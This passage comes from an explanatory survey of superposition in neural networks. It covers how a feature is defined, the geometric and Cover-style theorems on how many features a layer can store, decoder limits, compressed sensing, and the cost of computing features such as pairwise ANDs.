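The case for a causal definition is that a network can contain information it does not use. Shi and colleagues note that a feature can be described accurately in words yet play no part in the network's computation. They grade evidence on a scale from showing that a property is present in the activation vectors to explaining the computation, and reserve the higher grades for studies that intervene. Under a causal definition, the U-shaped arrangement of numbers would not count as a feature, but the weekday circle in Mistral 7B would. GPT-2 has the same circle but cannot answer the questions,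 so the circle would count there only if some other behaviour depended on it.

Even with interventions, what counts as a feature depends partly on the researcher's choices. The same patching results support counting the circle as one feature if the algorithm has one variable for the starting day, or as seven if it has seven on-off variables. A question about weekends might need only one direction in the plane, the one that separates Saturday and Sunday from the other days. Strong interventions can also push a network into states it would never reach by itself, where a direction may affect the output even if it had no role before the intervention. Sharkey and colleagues judge that current methods for decomposing networks into their natural parts lack solid theoretical foundations.

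### Working without a definition

Some researchers see no urgency in choosing a definition. When Elhage and colleagues declined to settle on one, they cited Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, which describes how mathematicians kept revising their definition of a polyhedron as new counterexamples appeared. Olah cites the same book in his note for Anthropic. He doubts that any of his own definitions will last, but argues that an imperfect framework can still be productive. The search for multidimensional features gives this some support, since it used dictionaries built on the assumption that features are one-dimensional, and its results challenged that assumption.

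A definition can evolve in Lakatos's sense only if it is clear enough for a counterexample to refute it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* argues that researchers should make their assumptions explicit so that they can tell real empirical obstacles from artefacts of how they explain things. Suppose a team searches a layer for interpretable directions and finds none that account for some behaviour. The layer may not work by directions at all, or it may use directions that mean nothing to people. As long as "feature" means something a person can interpret, the team cannot tell these possibilities apart.

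This is the strongest reason for wanting a definition that does not depend on human interpretation. Bereska and Gavves favour such a definition, and would count a model's independent components as features whether or not they match human concepts. Precision alone is not enough, however. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) notes that deep learning theory already has a precise definition of feature learning, based on how a certain measure of similarity between inputs changes during training, but that it offers little help in interpreting a network. Definitions based on sparsity, irreducibility or causal role come closer to what is needed. But a person still has to choose the penalty for an active latent, the width of the band around a line, or the algorithm to compare the network with, and in the weekday example each of these choices can change the number of features.

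## When the claim is true by definition and when it could be false

The statement that neural networks use superposition could be any of five claims. The weakest is that a layer can store more features than it has dimensions, and the strongest is that such features account for everything a network does. The five claims require different kinds of evidence, and several of them are theorems under some definitions of a feature.

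### Five claims under one name

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A layer can store more features than dimensions, along overlapping directions | A proof or a single worked example | A proof that no decoder could recover the values |
| Some trained network does this | One trained network with known features | A demonstration that training never finds such a solution |
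| Trained language models do this | More features than dimensions in a model whose features nobody chose | A full list of the model's features that fits into separate dimensions |
| This is why neurons are polysemantic | Fewer polysemantic neurons once features no longer have to share dimensions | Equally many polysemantic neurons in layers with room to spare |
| Features of this kind account for everything a network does | An explanation in terms of features that predicts all of the network's behaviour | One mechanism that works in another way |

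The earlier example of three features in a plane proves the mildest claim. Small networks show that training can produce superposition. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which describes features extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, cites the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues as showing that superposition "definitely occurs in at least some situations". The features in those networks formed pentagons and tetrahedra, but Elhage and colleagues suspected that this regular geometry was at least partly specific to their set-up.

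Nobody chose the features of a language model, so there is no known list to check its directions against. Polysemantic neurons can also form without superposition, so finding superposition in a language model would not show that superposition is their main cause.

If language models use superposition, then some trained network does, and overlapping storage is possible. But neither of those two claims implies that language models use superposition.

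### More directions than dimensions

Superposition becomes a theorem if we assume that a layer with m dimensions has more than m nonzero feature directions, because they cannot then all be orthogonal to one another.

To see why, suppose that k nonzero directions w₁, …, w_k are all at right angles to each other, and that some weighted sum of them is zero:

c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + c_k w_k = 0.

Suppose the nonzero weight vectors w₁, …, wₖ are mutually orthogonal and c₁w₁ + … + cₖwₖ = 0. Taking the inner product of both sides with w₁ removes every term except the first and leaves c₁‖w₁‖² = 0. Since w₁ is not zero, c₁ must be zero. The same step works for every other coefficient, so the vectors are linearly independent. An m-dimensional space can have at most m linearly independent vectors, so any set of more than m nonzero weight vectors includes two that are not orthogonal.

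Prieto and colleagues write that a model which linearly represents more concepts than it has dimensions "must encode them in superposition". The overlap follows from geometry alone, regardless of training or data. Only the premise, that the model has more feature directions than dimensions, is empirical.

As Shi and colleagues point out, counting directions does not establish that every feature overlaps with another, or that any decoder can recover the features' values. For example, four features in three dimensions could have the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1). Only the last two overlap, and the other two each have a dimension to themselves.

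### Properties that a line can separate

Another way to make the claim a theorem is to count as a feature any yes-or-no property for which a linear boundary can separate the "yes" inputs from the "no" inputs. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, call this the standard definition of linear representation.

A layer with two neurons maps ten inputs to ten activation vectors, which are points in a plane. A yes-or-no property gives each point one of two labels, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible labellings. If no three points lie on one line, a straight line can separate the two labels in exactly 92 of these labellings, by a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965.

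Orhan (2014) derives the general result in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* by adding points one at a time. In a plane, let L(p) be the number of labellings of p points that a line can separate, and add one more point.

- If a line that separates an old labelling can pass through the new point, a slight shift of the line puts the new point on either side. The old labelling then gives two new ones.
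- If no separating line can pass through the new point, the old labelling fixes the new point's label and gives only one new labelling.

So L(p + 1) equals L(p) plus the number of old labellings that a line through the new point can separate. To find that number, rotate a line about the new point through a full turn, keeping track of which side is "yes". The line crosses each of the p old points twice, and never two at once, because no three points share a line. Each crossing changes one label, so the full turn produces 2p different labellings. Therefore

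L(p + 1) = L(p) + 2p.

For one through ten points, the number of labellings a line can produce is 2, 4, 8, 14, 22, 32, 44, 58, 74 and 92. Four is the smallest number of points for which some labellings are impossible. If the points are the corners of a square, a line cannot separate one pair of opposite corners from the other, which rules out two of the 16 labellings. For the seven points on the weekday circle, two of the 44 labellings give every day the same label, which leaves the 42 properties that a threshold can read.

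For p points in m dimensions, the formula is

2 × [C(p − 1, 0) + C(p − 1, 1) + … + C(p − 1, m)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For ten points in a plane this gives 2 × (1 + 9 + 36) = 92. Cover's original count is for boundaries through the origin. *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (2023) describes the conversion: give every point an extra coordinate equal to 1, and a boundary anywhere in m dimensions becomes a boundary through the origin in m + 1. Special arrangements give fewer labellings, as *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes. Ten points on a single line allow only 20. The mathematics is much older than neural networks, and Cover and Efron trace a closely related theorem to Jakob Steiner, who proved it for two and three dimensions in 1826.

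The two-neuron layer has 45 features in two dimensions, if we leave out the two constant labellings and count a property and its negation as one. It would have 45 whatever the inputs were, with or without training, so on this definition superposition follows from the geometry of the plane.

The same theorem shows when separability is informative. In a layer with 1,000 dimensions, a linear boundary can fit any labelling of up to 1,001 points in general position, so a probe's success on that few inputs is not evidence about the network. With 2,002 points, a boundary can fit exactly half of all labellings. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) proves that once the number of points exceeds twice the number of dimensions by any fixed proportion, the chance that a random labelling is separable shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. A researcher who names one property in advance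 and finds it separable on a million inputs has therefore learned something about the network, but the total number of separable properties is not informative in this way.

Hänni and colleagues object to separability for a different reason, which is that a network may be unable to use a property that is merely separable. The gap between the "yes" and "no" points can be arbitrarily small. Two properties can each be separable while their conjunction is not, and even a further layer of neurons may not make it so. Their stricter definition requires a read-off vector r for each feature such that

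|r · h − f| < ε

on every input, where f is 0 or 1 and r may include a constant term. On the weekday circle, no choice of r keeps the worst error for "is it Monday?" below about 0.40. At a tolerance of 0.1, none of the seven days would count as a feature.

A layer can satisfy even this definition without training. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random weights represents, in the strict sense, whether each pair of its sparse inputs is active together, and these pairs can far outnumber the neurons. A large number of readable features is therefore not enough to show that training put them there.

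### A definition that a layer can fail

The definition that Shi and colleagues use, which requires both overlap and recovery, comes from Prieto and colleagues and leaves room for a negative result. It applies to a layer that stores d features as h = f₁w₁ + … + f_d w_d in fewer than d dimensions. The score of a decoder ψ on feature i is

R²ᵢ = 1 − E[(fᵢ − ψ(h)ᵢ)²] / Var(fᵢ),

where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means no better than always guessing the feature's average value. A set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

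- Each feature's direction has a nonzero inner product with the direction of at least one other feature in the set.
- A single decoder scores at least 1 − ε on every feature in the set, where ε is a stated tolerance.

The rotated layer from earlier fails the overlap condition, and features that interfere too often fail the recovery condition.

Whether the claim holds depends on four choices, and a researcher who makes them after seeing the results can nearly always get the answer they prefer. Shi and colleagues analyze the smallest possible case, two features in one dimension. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the layer stores h = f₁ − f₂. A ReLU decoder reads positive values of h as the first feature and negative values as the second. It errs only when both features are active, because h is then 0 and the decoder returns 0 for both. This happens with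 probability p², and each feature has variance p(1 − p), so the decoder's R² for each feature is 1 − p/(1 − p). The best linear decoder has an R² of 0.5 however rare the features are.

| How often each feature is active | Score with the ReLU decoder | Score with the best linear decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 10% of inputs | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 30% of inputs | 0.57 | 0.50 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, these features are in superposition only if they are active on fewer than about 5% of inputs and the decoder is allowed to use a ReLU. With a tolerance of 0.5, every entry in the table passes. A test for superposition therefore has to specify the input distribution, the class of decoders and the tolerance in advance. Prieto and colleagues call superposition linear when a linear decoder is good enough and non-linear when it is not.

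The remaining choice, the feature set, can do the most damage. Return to the two-neuron layer in which "French" has one neuron and "dog" has the other, so that h = (f₁, f₂). Nobody would call this superposition. Now add "French plus dog" to the list, with the value f₁ + f₂. The same activation vector is also a sum of three directions:

f₁(0, −1) + f₂(−1, 0) + (f₁ + f₂)(1, 1) = (f₁, f₂).

Each of these directions overlaps with at least one other, and a linear decoder recovers all three values exactly. The layer now satisfies the definition, with three features in two dimensions, although the network has not changed.

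Less extreme cases of this also occur in real data. Prieto and colleagues show that if the feature values vary in no more than m independent ways, a linear decoder can recover all of them from m dimensions. Passing the test can therefore result from redundancy among the listed features as well as from efficient packing by the network.

Prieto and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have to postulate the feature set of a trained model. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) propose making such assumptions explicit. Every claim of linear representation would name one feature, one model, one location in the model and one input distribution, along with an error measure and a tolerance. It would also specify whether the model uses the feature or whether the feature can only be read from it. By their count, the number of papers using the phrase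 "linear representation hypothesis" rose from 11 in 2023 to 447 in 2025. A substantial fraction of the papers they reviewed invoke the hypothesis to justify a method instead of testing it.

### Packing degree and levels of claim

Two overlapping features in a layer with a thousand dimensions can satisfy Prieto and colleagues' definition, but the dispute is about layers with more features than dimensions. Shi and colleagues therefore introduce the packing degree, the size of the largest set of features in superposition divided by the number of dimensions. If it is above 1, a decoder can read more features than the layer has dimensions.

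In the one-dimensional example, the packing degree is 2 for a ReLU decoder if the features are rare enough, and 0 for linear decoders at any tolerance below 0.5. A layer that stores m features at right angles has a packing degree of 0 rather than 1, because none of its features overlap. The packing degree also depends on which features are listed, so the layer with "French plus dog" scores 1.5.

Shi and colleagues separately compare a layer's error with that of the best arrangement without overlap, to see whether overlap reduces error. A simple version of this comparison, in the one-dimensional case, starts with a layer that stores one feature perfectly and always reports the other as absent. Its total squared error is p, while sharing the dimension gives 2p². If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, sharing cuts the error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

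These measures take the directions as given. For claims about real networks, Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels:

1. *Representation.* Some decoder predicts the feature's value from h better than a stated guess made without h.
2. *Accessibility.* A decoder from a stated class recovers the value to a stated tolerance.
3. *Identification.* Researchers recover the feature directions themselves from activation vectors, apart from their order, sign and scale.
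4. *Functional substitution.* The network behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces h.
5. *Causal deployment.* Changing the feature changes the network's behaviour through the claimed pathway.
6. *Mechanistic faithfulness.* The explanation in terms of features correctly predicts the results of changes that researchers did not use to construct it.

Meeting one level does not guarantee meeting the levels before or after it. A decoder can recover feature values even when the data do not determine the feature directions, and a reconstruction can preserve the original model's behaviour while computing it differently. Shi and colleagues place the patching experiments on the weekday circle at the level of causal deployment, for the questions tested. Those experiments do not identify the underlying features, so they did not settle whether the weekdays are one circular feature or seven separate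 ones.

Prieto and colleagues' recovery condition is a claim of accessibility. To show that a language model has more features than dimensions in their sense, researchers would have to fix a list of features in advance and show that more than m of them are accessible at once. The claim that features account for everything a network does would require mechanistic faithfulness for the entire network.

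### The strong feature hypothesis

In 2024 Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued against this boldest claim, which Smith called the "strong feature hypothesis". Smith began with an ambiguity in the linear representation hypothesis. As Lee and colleagues restate the distinction, the weak form is that networks represent some of the features they use as directions, and the strong form is that they represent all of them that way. The strong feature hypothesis adds that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation. If all this were true, a long enough catalogue of features would completely describe the network. Smith accepted the weak form and found superposition itself much less contentious.

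One objection is that the world may not divide into simple concepts that a catalogue could list. "Dog" might be one concept or a collection of breeds. Similarly, in the earlier example of coloured shapes, a large dictionary might learn a latent for every combination even though the model represents colour and shape separately. The longer catalogue would then be the worse description. Smith also pointed out that a network's internal variables need not correspond to anything in its input or output. A loop counter in a program has a clear function, but someone who saw only which inputs made it large would struggle to work out what that function was.

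Smith's other main argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system can represent something tacitly, through how it is disposed to behave, without any internal symbol for it. The chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because a search through many continuations favoured it, in which case the reason for the choice is spread over the whole search rather than held in a single variable. Even where an explicit variable exists, finding it can leave part of the behaviour unexplained. An "Arabic" feature shows where a model records that a text is in Arabic, but not how the model recognised the language. Explanations of this sort must eventually reach some computation that does not consist of reading another feature.

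AlphaZero's search runs in ordinary code outside its neural network, so the example proves that tacit representation is possible, but not that language models depend on it. Smith did not expect to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. The argument weakens the idea that a complete catalogue of features must exist more than it weakens the case for any particular feature that researchers have found.

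### Absorbing counterexamples

One counterexample should be enough to refute the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues list several, including the circular representation of weekdays and a recurrent network that encodes a token's position in concentric layers instead of along a direction. But a defender can reply by adding features, for example by treating each of the seven days as a separate feature.

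Nothing in the bare hypothesis limits how many features can be added. In the extreme case, every input gets its own feature, which is 1 on that input and 0 on all others, with the input's activation vector as its direction. Every activation vector is then exactly a sum of scaled directions. Only one feature is active at a time, and a decoder can recover them all as long as no two inputs share an activation vector. With more inputs than dimensions, almost any layer would satisfy Prieto and colleagues' definition of superposition. But such a list explains nothing, and it fails on any new input because it has no feature for it. Adding features is therefore harmless only if the enlarged list has to work on inputs that weren't used to make it.

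Revising the list of features can also be good science. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Nanda and colleagues of a GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell black stones from white ones were right only 62% to 75% of the time, which looked like evidence of a nonlinear representation. Probes trained to tell "my" stones from "your" stones were right 99% of the time. This revision replaced one distinction with another without lengthening the list, and the new distinction could easily have failed the same test.

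Lee and colleagues consider the weak form harder to refute, because its defender can say that any counterexample was not one of the "some" features. They question whether it should be called a hypothesis. It is better understood as an existence claim, which the Othello result is enough to establish. How much of a network it covers remains uncertain.

Readers who replied to Smith raised the problem of absorption. One doubted that existing methods could distinguish a false strong hypothesis from a true one whose features people cannot interpret. Another asked what experiment could do so even in principle, and suspected that the answer would require a definition of features that does not rely on human interpretation. Smith answered that a structure that had a clear algorithmic function but did not fit the feature model would be strong counterevidence, and cited the weekday circle as a problem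 for purely one-dimensional features. Smith agreed that a vaguer definition could probably save the hypothesis, but considered the need for such changes evidence against it.

The questioner then proposed an obvious counterexample, the transformer layers that apply a nonlinear function to each neuron. Smith replied that, in the superposition picture, these layers approximately manipulate linear directions, and anything else they do behaves like noise. That reply makes the hypothesis testable again, because researchers can remove the supposed noise and see whether the network still works. As the questioner observed, the hypothesis would be a weak claim if it allowed any nonlinear operation on the directions.

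A different reply gave a general argument for treating features as directions. A network that combines several properties has to keep them distinguishable, and a network that makes a decision based on a property needs a boundary, which has a direction at right angles to it. Where a layer has to do both, a direction for each property is a natural solution. This is a good reason to expect many features to be directions, but it does not cover properties that a network combines but never uses to make a decision.

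In a later review, Smith judged the original argument too cautious, though a version of the hypothesis that didn't require human interpretability seemed easier to defend. Smith had also noted that a strong version should predict convergence. If a network has a definite set of true features, then dictionaries that are wide enough and tuned well enough should converge on that set, perhaps with a visible change in performance once they reach the right size. Smith knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models.

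## What has been proved about storing and recovering features

The theorems about superposition assume that a layer has the form h = f₁w₁ + … + f_d w_d, with d features in m dimensions. In most of them, the mathematician also chooses the directions wᵢ. They therefore show what a layer could store and which decoders could read it, but not whether training produces such a layer.

### Two features in one dimension

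The earlier layer h = f₁ − f₂ stores two independent on-off features in one dimension. Each feature is active with probability p. A ReLU decoder is wrong only when both are active, so its R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 0.95 at p = 0.05. The best linear decoder has an R² of only 0.5.

A linear decoder can only multiply h by a constant and add another constant. Its best possible R² is the squared correlation between f₁ and h. Each feature has variance p(1 − p). Because the two are independent, the covariance of f₁ and h is also p(1 − p), and the variance of h is 2p(1 − p). The squared correlation is therefore

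[p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p) × 2p(1 − p)] = 1/2,

whatever the value of p. Half of the variance in h comes from the other feature, and no choice of constants can remove it.

The same limit applies to larger layers. For d uncorrelated features with equal variance stored in m dimensions, the average R² of a linear decoder is at most m/d. This follows from a bound that Shi and colleagues derive from matrix rank. Encoding the features and then decoding them linearly multiplies their values by a d × d matrix, which would be the identity if recovery were perfect. Since everything passes through m dimensions, the matrix has rank at most m, and even the closest such matrix to the identity loses d − m of the d units of variance. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the average R² can't exceed about 0.004.

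### Three features in a plane

If three features are never negative and are stored along directions 120 degrees apart, a ReLU decoder recovers them exactly when only one is active. Before the ReLU, the decoder's output for the first feature is f₁ − ½f₂ − ½f₃, and the other two outputs follow the same pattern.

When two features are active, the ReLU decoder makes errors that a better decoder can avoid. In the earlier example, with the French feature at strength 2 and the dog feature at strength 3, the readings are 0.5, 2 and −2.5. Subtracting the smallest reading from all three and dividing by 1.5 gives 2, 3 and 0, the correct strengths. This works whenever at least one feature is inactive. Each reading equals 1.5 times the feature's value minus half the sum of all three values, so an inactive feature always has the smallest reading. A ReLU that acts on each reading separately can't do this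 because it doesn't compare them.

When all three features are active, no decoder can recover their strengths from h. The three directions add up to zero, so raising all three strengths by the same amount leaves h unchanged. For example, strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 give the same h as 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and three equal strengths give the same h as an input with no active features.

### How many directions fit

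Most claims about the capacity of wide layers rest on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984. It shows that d points can be mapped into a number of dimensions proportional to log d with almost no change in the distances between them. Applied to perpendicular directions, it implies that the number of almost perpendicular directions in a layer can grow exponentially with the layer's width.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* gives a short proof of this version. Build each direction from m coin flips, with every entry equal to 1/√m or −1/√m, so that its length is 1. The cosine between two such directions is an average of m random signs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, the chance that it exceeds μ in size is at most 2exp(−mμ²/2). There are fewer than d²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair exceeds μ is at most

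d² exp(−mμ²/2).

If this number is below 1, at least one arrangement keeps every cosine within μ. With μ = 0.1, the formula guarantees about 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions. Doubling the number of dimensions squares the number of directions, to about 780 million.

The Welch bound limits how small the overlaps can be. Put the inner products of all d unit directions in a d × d table. The diagonal entries are 1, so the table's eigenvalues add up to d, and at most m of them are nonzero. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal, which makes it at least d²/m. That sum is also the sum of the squares of all the entries in the table. Subtracting the d ones on the diagonal leaves at least d(d − m)/m for the overlaps. Dividing by the d(d − 1) off-diagonal entries gives the average squared overlap, and the largest overlap can't be smaller than the average allows:

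largest |cosine| ≥ √[(d − m) / (m(d − 1))].

Any three directions in a plane include a pair with a cosine of at least 1/2 in absolute value. Spacing them 120 degrees apart meets this bound, so that arrangement is the best possible. Any million directions in 4,096 dimensions include a pair with a cosine of at least about 0.016 in absolute value.

Random directions come close to the bound on average, with a typical cosine of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. A network would therefore gain little from arranging unrelated features carefully if only their average overlap mattered. The worst pair may overlap much more, since the coin-flip argument guarantees only that, with 99% probability, no cosine among a million random directions exceeds 0.13. Neither result involves a decoder, and small overlaps add up when several features are active at once.

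### One linear map for every input

Suppose that at most k features are active at once, each with a value between −1 and 1. If no two directions have a cosine above μ, the interference in any reading is at most kμ. To keep it below a tolerance ε, the cosines have to stay below ε/k. Substituting this into the packing formula gives a sufficient width proportional to

k² log d / ε².

The number of features can grow exponentially with the width, but doubling the number active at once requires about four times the width.

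The main theorem of *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* gives a lower bound on the width needed for linear decoding. If one linear map has to read each of d features to within ε on every input with at most k active features, and k is much smaller than d, the width must be at least of order (k²/log k) × log(d/k). This holds even if the decoder reads a feature along a different vector from the one that stores it.

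The proof uses the inner products bᵢ · wⱼ, where bᵢ is the vector that reads feature i and wⱼ is the direction of feature j. These form a d × d matrix with rank at most m. The diagonal entries must be close to 1 so that each reading detects its own feature. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only tiny entries elsewhere must have high rank. If m is too small, every sufficiently large group of features therefore contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem, a result in graph theory, then implies that some feature receives that much interference from at least 2k others. At least k of these push its reading in the same direction, so an input that activates exactly k of those features produces an error above ε.

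Applying a ReLU to each reading does not lower the required width. The paper proves the same lower bound for on-off features that a decoder only has to detect, and a ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so it can't separate inputs that no threshold on the original readings could separate. In the one-dimensional example, the ReLU raised R² from 0.5 to 0.95 by removing the negative readings, but a threshold on h would have detected the first feature in the same cases.

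The paper also shows that the angles between feature directions can be a misleading guide to interference. Adding the same long vector a to nearly perpendicular vectors cᵢ gives feature directions wᵢ = cᵢ + a that are almost parallel. If each feature is read with bᵢ = cᵢ + b, where b is another long vector nearly perpendicular to a and to every cᵢ, then bᵢ · wⱼ is still close to cᵢ · cⱼ, so the features interfere very little. Low interference requires a small overlap between one feature's direction and another feature's reading vector. If the directions and reading vectors all have lengths close to 1, the directions must also be nearly perpendicular to each other, but a trained network need not meet that length restriction.

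### Typical inputs are cheaper

The quadratic width requirement comes from the worst possible input, in which all k active features shift some reading in the same direction. On a typical input, interference from different features partly cancels. Each overlap is about 1/√m, where m is the width, and the sum of k random overlaps grows like √k, so the total interference is about √(k/m). Keeping it small requires a width proportional to k instead of k².

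Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves a precise version. Fix any set of k active features and draw all d directions at random. Without noise, every reading is within ε of the correct value with probability at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ (2k/ε²) × ln(2d/δ).

For a million features with ten active, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, about 1,530 dimensions are enough. To guarantee the same tolerance on every input, the coin-flip construction needs about 26,000 dimensions, roughly 17 times as many. Both widths are sufficient but might not be the smallest possible.

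Vompa's theorem assumes that the directions are random and independent of which features occur together. Training may break this assumption. A network could place features that often occur together, such as "December" and "Christmas", so that their interference is helpful, as in the experiments of Prieto and colleagues, or so that it is harmful. An unusual combination of features might also produce much more interference than the average input.

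These theorems are consistent with the limit on linear decoders, which caps the average R² at 0.004 for a million uncorrelated features in 4,096 dimensions. The two are compatible because R² divides the error by the feature's variance, which is very small for rare features. If each of the million features is on for one input in 100,000, about ten are active at a time. The interference in a reading is then typically √(10/4,096), or about 0.05, when the features have random directions. Readings are near 1 for active features and near 0 for inactive ones, so a threshold of 0.5 almost always classifies them correctly. Yet the mean squared error of 0.0024 is about 240 times the feature's variance of 0.00001, so the raw readings have an R² far below zero.

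The same readings therefore meet the recovery condition in Prieto and colleagues' definition if the decoder may apply a threshold, but not if it has to be linear.

### Decoders that search for a sparse explanation

A decoder can do better if it searches for a sparse set of values that explains the activation vector. This is the approach of compressed sensing, a theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements that Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others developed in the 2000s. Its central theorem is that for a suitable choice of directions, a width of order

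k log(d/k)

is enough to recover every input with at most k active features exactly. The decoder, called basis pursuit, considers all lists of feature values that would produce the observed h and returns the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum.

This can work because two inputs with k active features each differ in at most 2k feature values. If no nonzero list with at most 2k nonzero values produces h = 0, then no two different inputs of this kind share an activation vector. The proof uses a stronger condition, the restricted isometry property, under which the layer approximately preserves the Euclidean length of every list with at most 2k nonzero values. Random directions satisfy this condition with high probability once the layer has the stated width.

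In the example with three directions in a plane, the lists that fit h for the French text that mentions a dog are (2 + t, 3 + t, t) for any number t. If features can't be negative, the sum is smallest at t = 0, so basis pursuit recovers the true values 2, 3 and 0. If they can be negative, it wrongly returns (0, 1, −2), which has a smaller sum of absolute values. The general guarantee doesn't apply here because two dimensions are too few for two active features.

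| Decoder | Inputs it has to handle | Sufficient width, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| One linear map, to a fixed tolerance | Every input with at most k active features | k² log d |
| One linear map, to a fixed tolerance | A given set of k features, with high probability over random directions | k log d |
| Basis pursuit, exactly | Every input with at most k active features | k log(d/k) |

The layer usually has enough information capacity. Specifying which ten of a million features are active takes about 178 bits. If each dimension can reliably take 256 distinct values, 23 dimensions could hold that much information, and 4,096 dimensions could hold almost 33,000 bits. The difficulty is arranging the information so that a simple decoder can use it and small errors stay small. Vompa points out that a layer could store a list of active features and their strengths very compactly, but a small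 error in one index would replace a feature with an unrelated one.

The difference between the decoders matters for interpretability because a neuron in the next layer can only take a weighted sum and apply an activation function, so it can't carry out basis pursuit in one step. The encoder of an ordinary sparse autoencoder has the same limitation, but a network with several layers could carry out an iterative search. In principle, a network could therefore store features too densely for a sparse autoencoder to recover and still recover them itself, though the theorems do not establish that any trained network does this.

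### Computing costs more than storing

A layer usually has to compute new features, such as "written in French and mentions a dog", as well as preserve existing ones. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that computing new features can require far more neurons than storing the results.

They considered networks that receive d on-off features and output a list of d′ new ones, each the AND of two inputs, which is on only when both inputs are on. The same architecture must be able to produce any such list with suitable weights.

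Their lower bound comes from counting. Different lists require different weights, so the weights need enough bits to specify which list the network computes. The same d′ outputs can appear in d′! orders, so specifying one order takes log₂(d′!) bits, or roughly d′ log d′. A layer with m neurons has about m² weights. With a constant number of layers and a constant number of bits per weight, the width must therefore be at least of order √(d′ log d′).

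The bound still holds if the network may give wrong answers on a fixed fraction of inputs, as long as that fraction is below one half. Adler and Shavit choose a large family of lists whose outputs differ on so many inputs that the permitted errors cannot make one list look like another, as in an error-correcting code, so each list in the family still needs its own setting of the weights.

The width needed to store features grows much more slowly than the width needed to compute with them. The widths below assume that each feature is either on or off. For storage, they also assume that at most two features are active at once, and for computation, a single layer with eight-bit weights.

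| Number of features | Width that suffices to store them | Width needed to compute any list of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | About 1,000 | At least 1,500 |
| 1 trillion | About 1,900 | At least 2.2 million |

Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that nearly reach their bound, using about √d′ log d′ neurons in a constant number of layers. In the simplest case, each output has a small random set of neurons, called its channel, that receives both relevant inputs. Each neuron adds its inputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so the result is 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. The channels overlap, which creates noise, but averaging over a channel reduces the noise and a later threshold removes it. The network can therefore pass exact results to another network of the same kind. Adler and Shavit needed more elaborate routing for inputs that contribute to many outputs.

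The lower bound applies to an architecture that can compute any list. A network that only has to compute one particular list may be much smaller. The bound also counts the order of the outputs and is weaker without that requirement. The construction relies on strong sparsity because its width grows exponentially with the number of active inputs. For a trained language model, the theorem suggests that the number of weights limits how many arbitrary new features a layer can compute. We can't use it to estimate how many a particular model does compute, because nobody knows how arbitrary those features are.

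### Every pair at once

Hänni and colleagues showed that a network can compute the ANDs of all pairs of d features with far fewer neurons than there are pairs. A million features have about 500 billion pairs. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it responds only when at least two of its inputs are on. To read the AND of "French" and "dog", a linear decoder averages the activations of the neurons connected to both. Some of those neurons also respond to other pairs, but with sparse inputs this happens rarely enough for the average to be accurate.

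For a fixed number of active features, the width grows only as a power of log d. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, it grows roughly as √d. These widths do not violate Adler and Shavit's bound, because the list of all pairs is always the same, so the weights do not have to encode which pairs to compute.

The growth rates are of little use for estimating practical network sizes. The construction with separate inputs requires a width proportional to (log d)⁸/ε². For d = 1 million features, Shi and colleagues calculate that (log₂ d)⁸ alone is about 25 billion. If the unspecified constant is 1 and the tolerance ε is 0.1, the formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons, five times as many as a network with a separate neuron for every pair of features.

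When a network repeats such computations over many layers, small errors in one layer can grow in the next. Hänni and colleagues propose inserting layers between the computing layers to reduce these errors. They argue that a network with these added layers can imitate a sparse logical circuit much wider than itself on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. Their main text only sketches a proof, and the result, like their others, covers only on-off features.

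### Readable without training

Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough layer with random weights already makes all these ANDs readable. For a ReLU layer without biases, a tolerance of ε requires a width of about 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

The decoder for a pair adds up the neurons whose weights from the two inputs have the same sign and subtracts the neurons whose weights have opposite signs. If only "French" is on, a neuron's output does not depend on its weight from "dog", so the two groups cancel on average. If both features are on, weights with the same sign reinforce each other and weights with opposite signs partly cancel. With standard normal weights and no other active inputs, the average output is then about 0.80 in the first group and 0.33 in the second, and the decoder uses this difference to detect that both features are on.

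A successful linear probe for a combination of properties is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the combination. The theorem could also explain why probes can read the XOR of arbitrary concepts from language models, a puzzling observation by Samuel Marks that Hänni and colleagues cite. XOR means that exactly one of two properties is present. It equals the first plus the second minus twice their AND, so a linear decoder that can read those three can also read the XOR.

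The theorem does not show that every probe result arises this way. Its decoder uses knowledge of the layer's weights, and a probe trained on limited data may fail to find that decoder. The argument applies most directly to combinations of properties that the layer receives as input.

### Recovering the directions themselves

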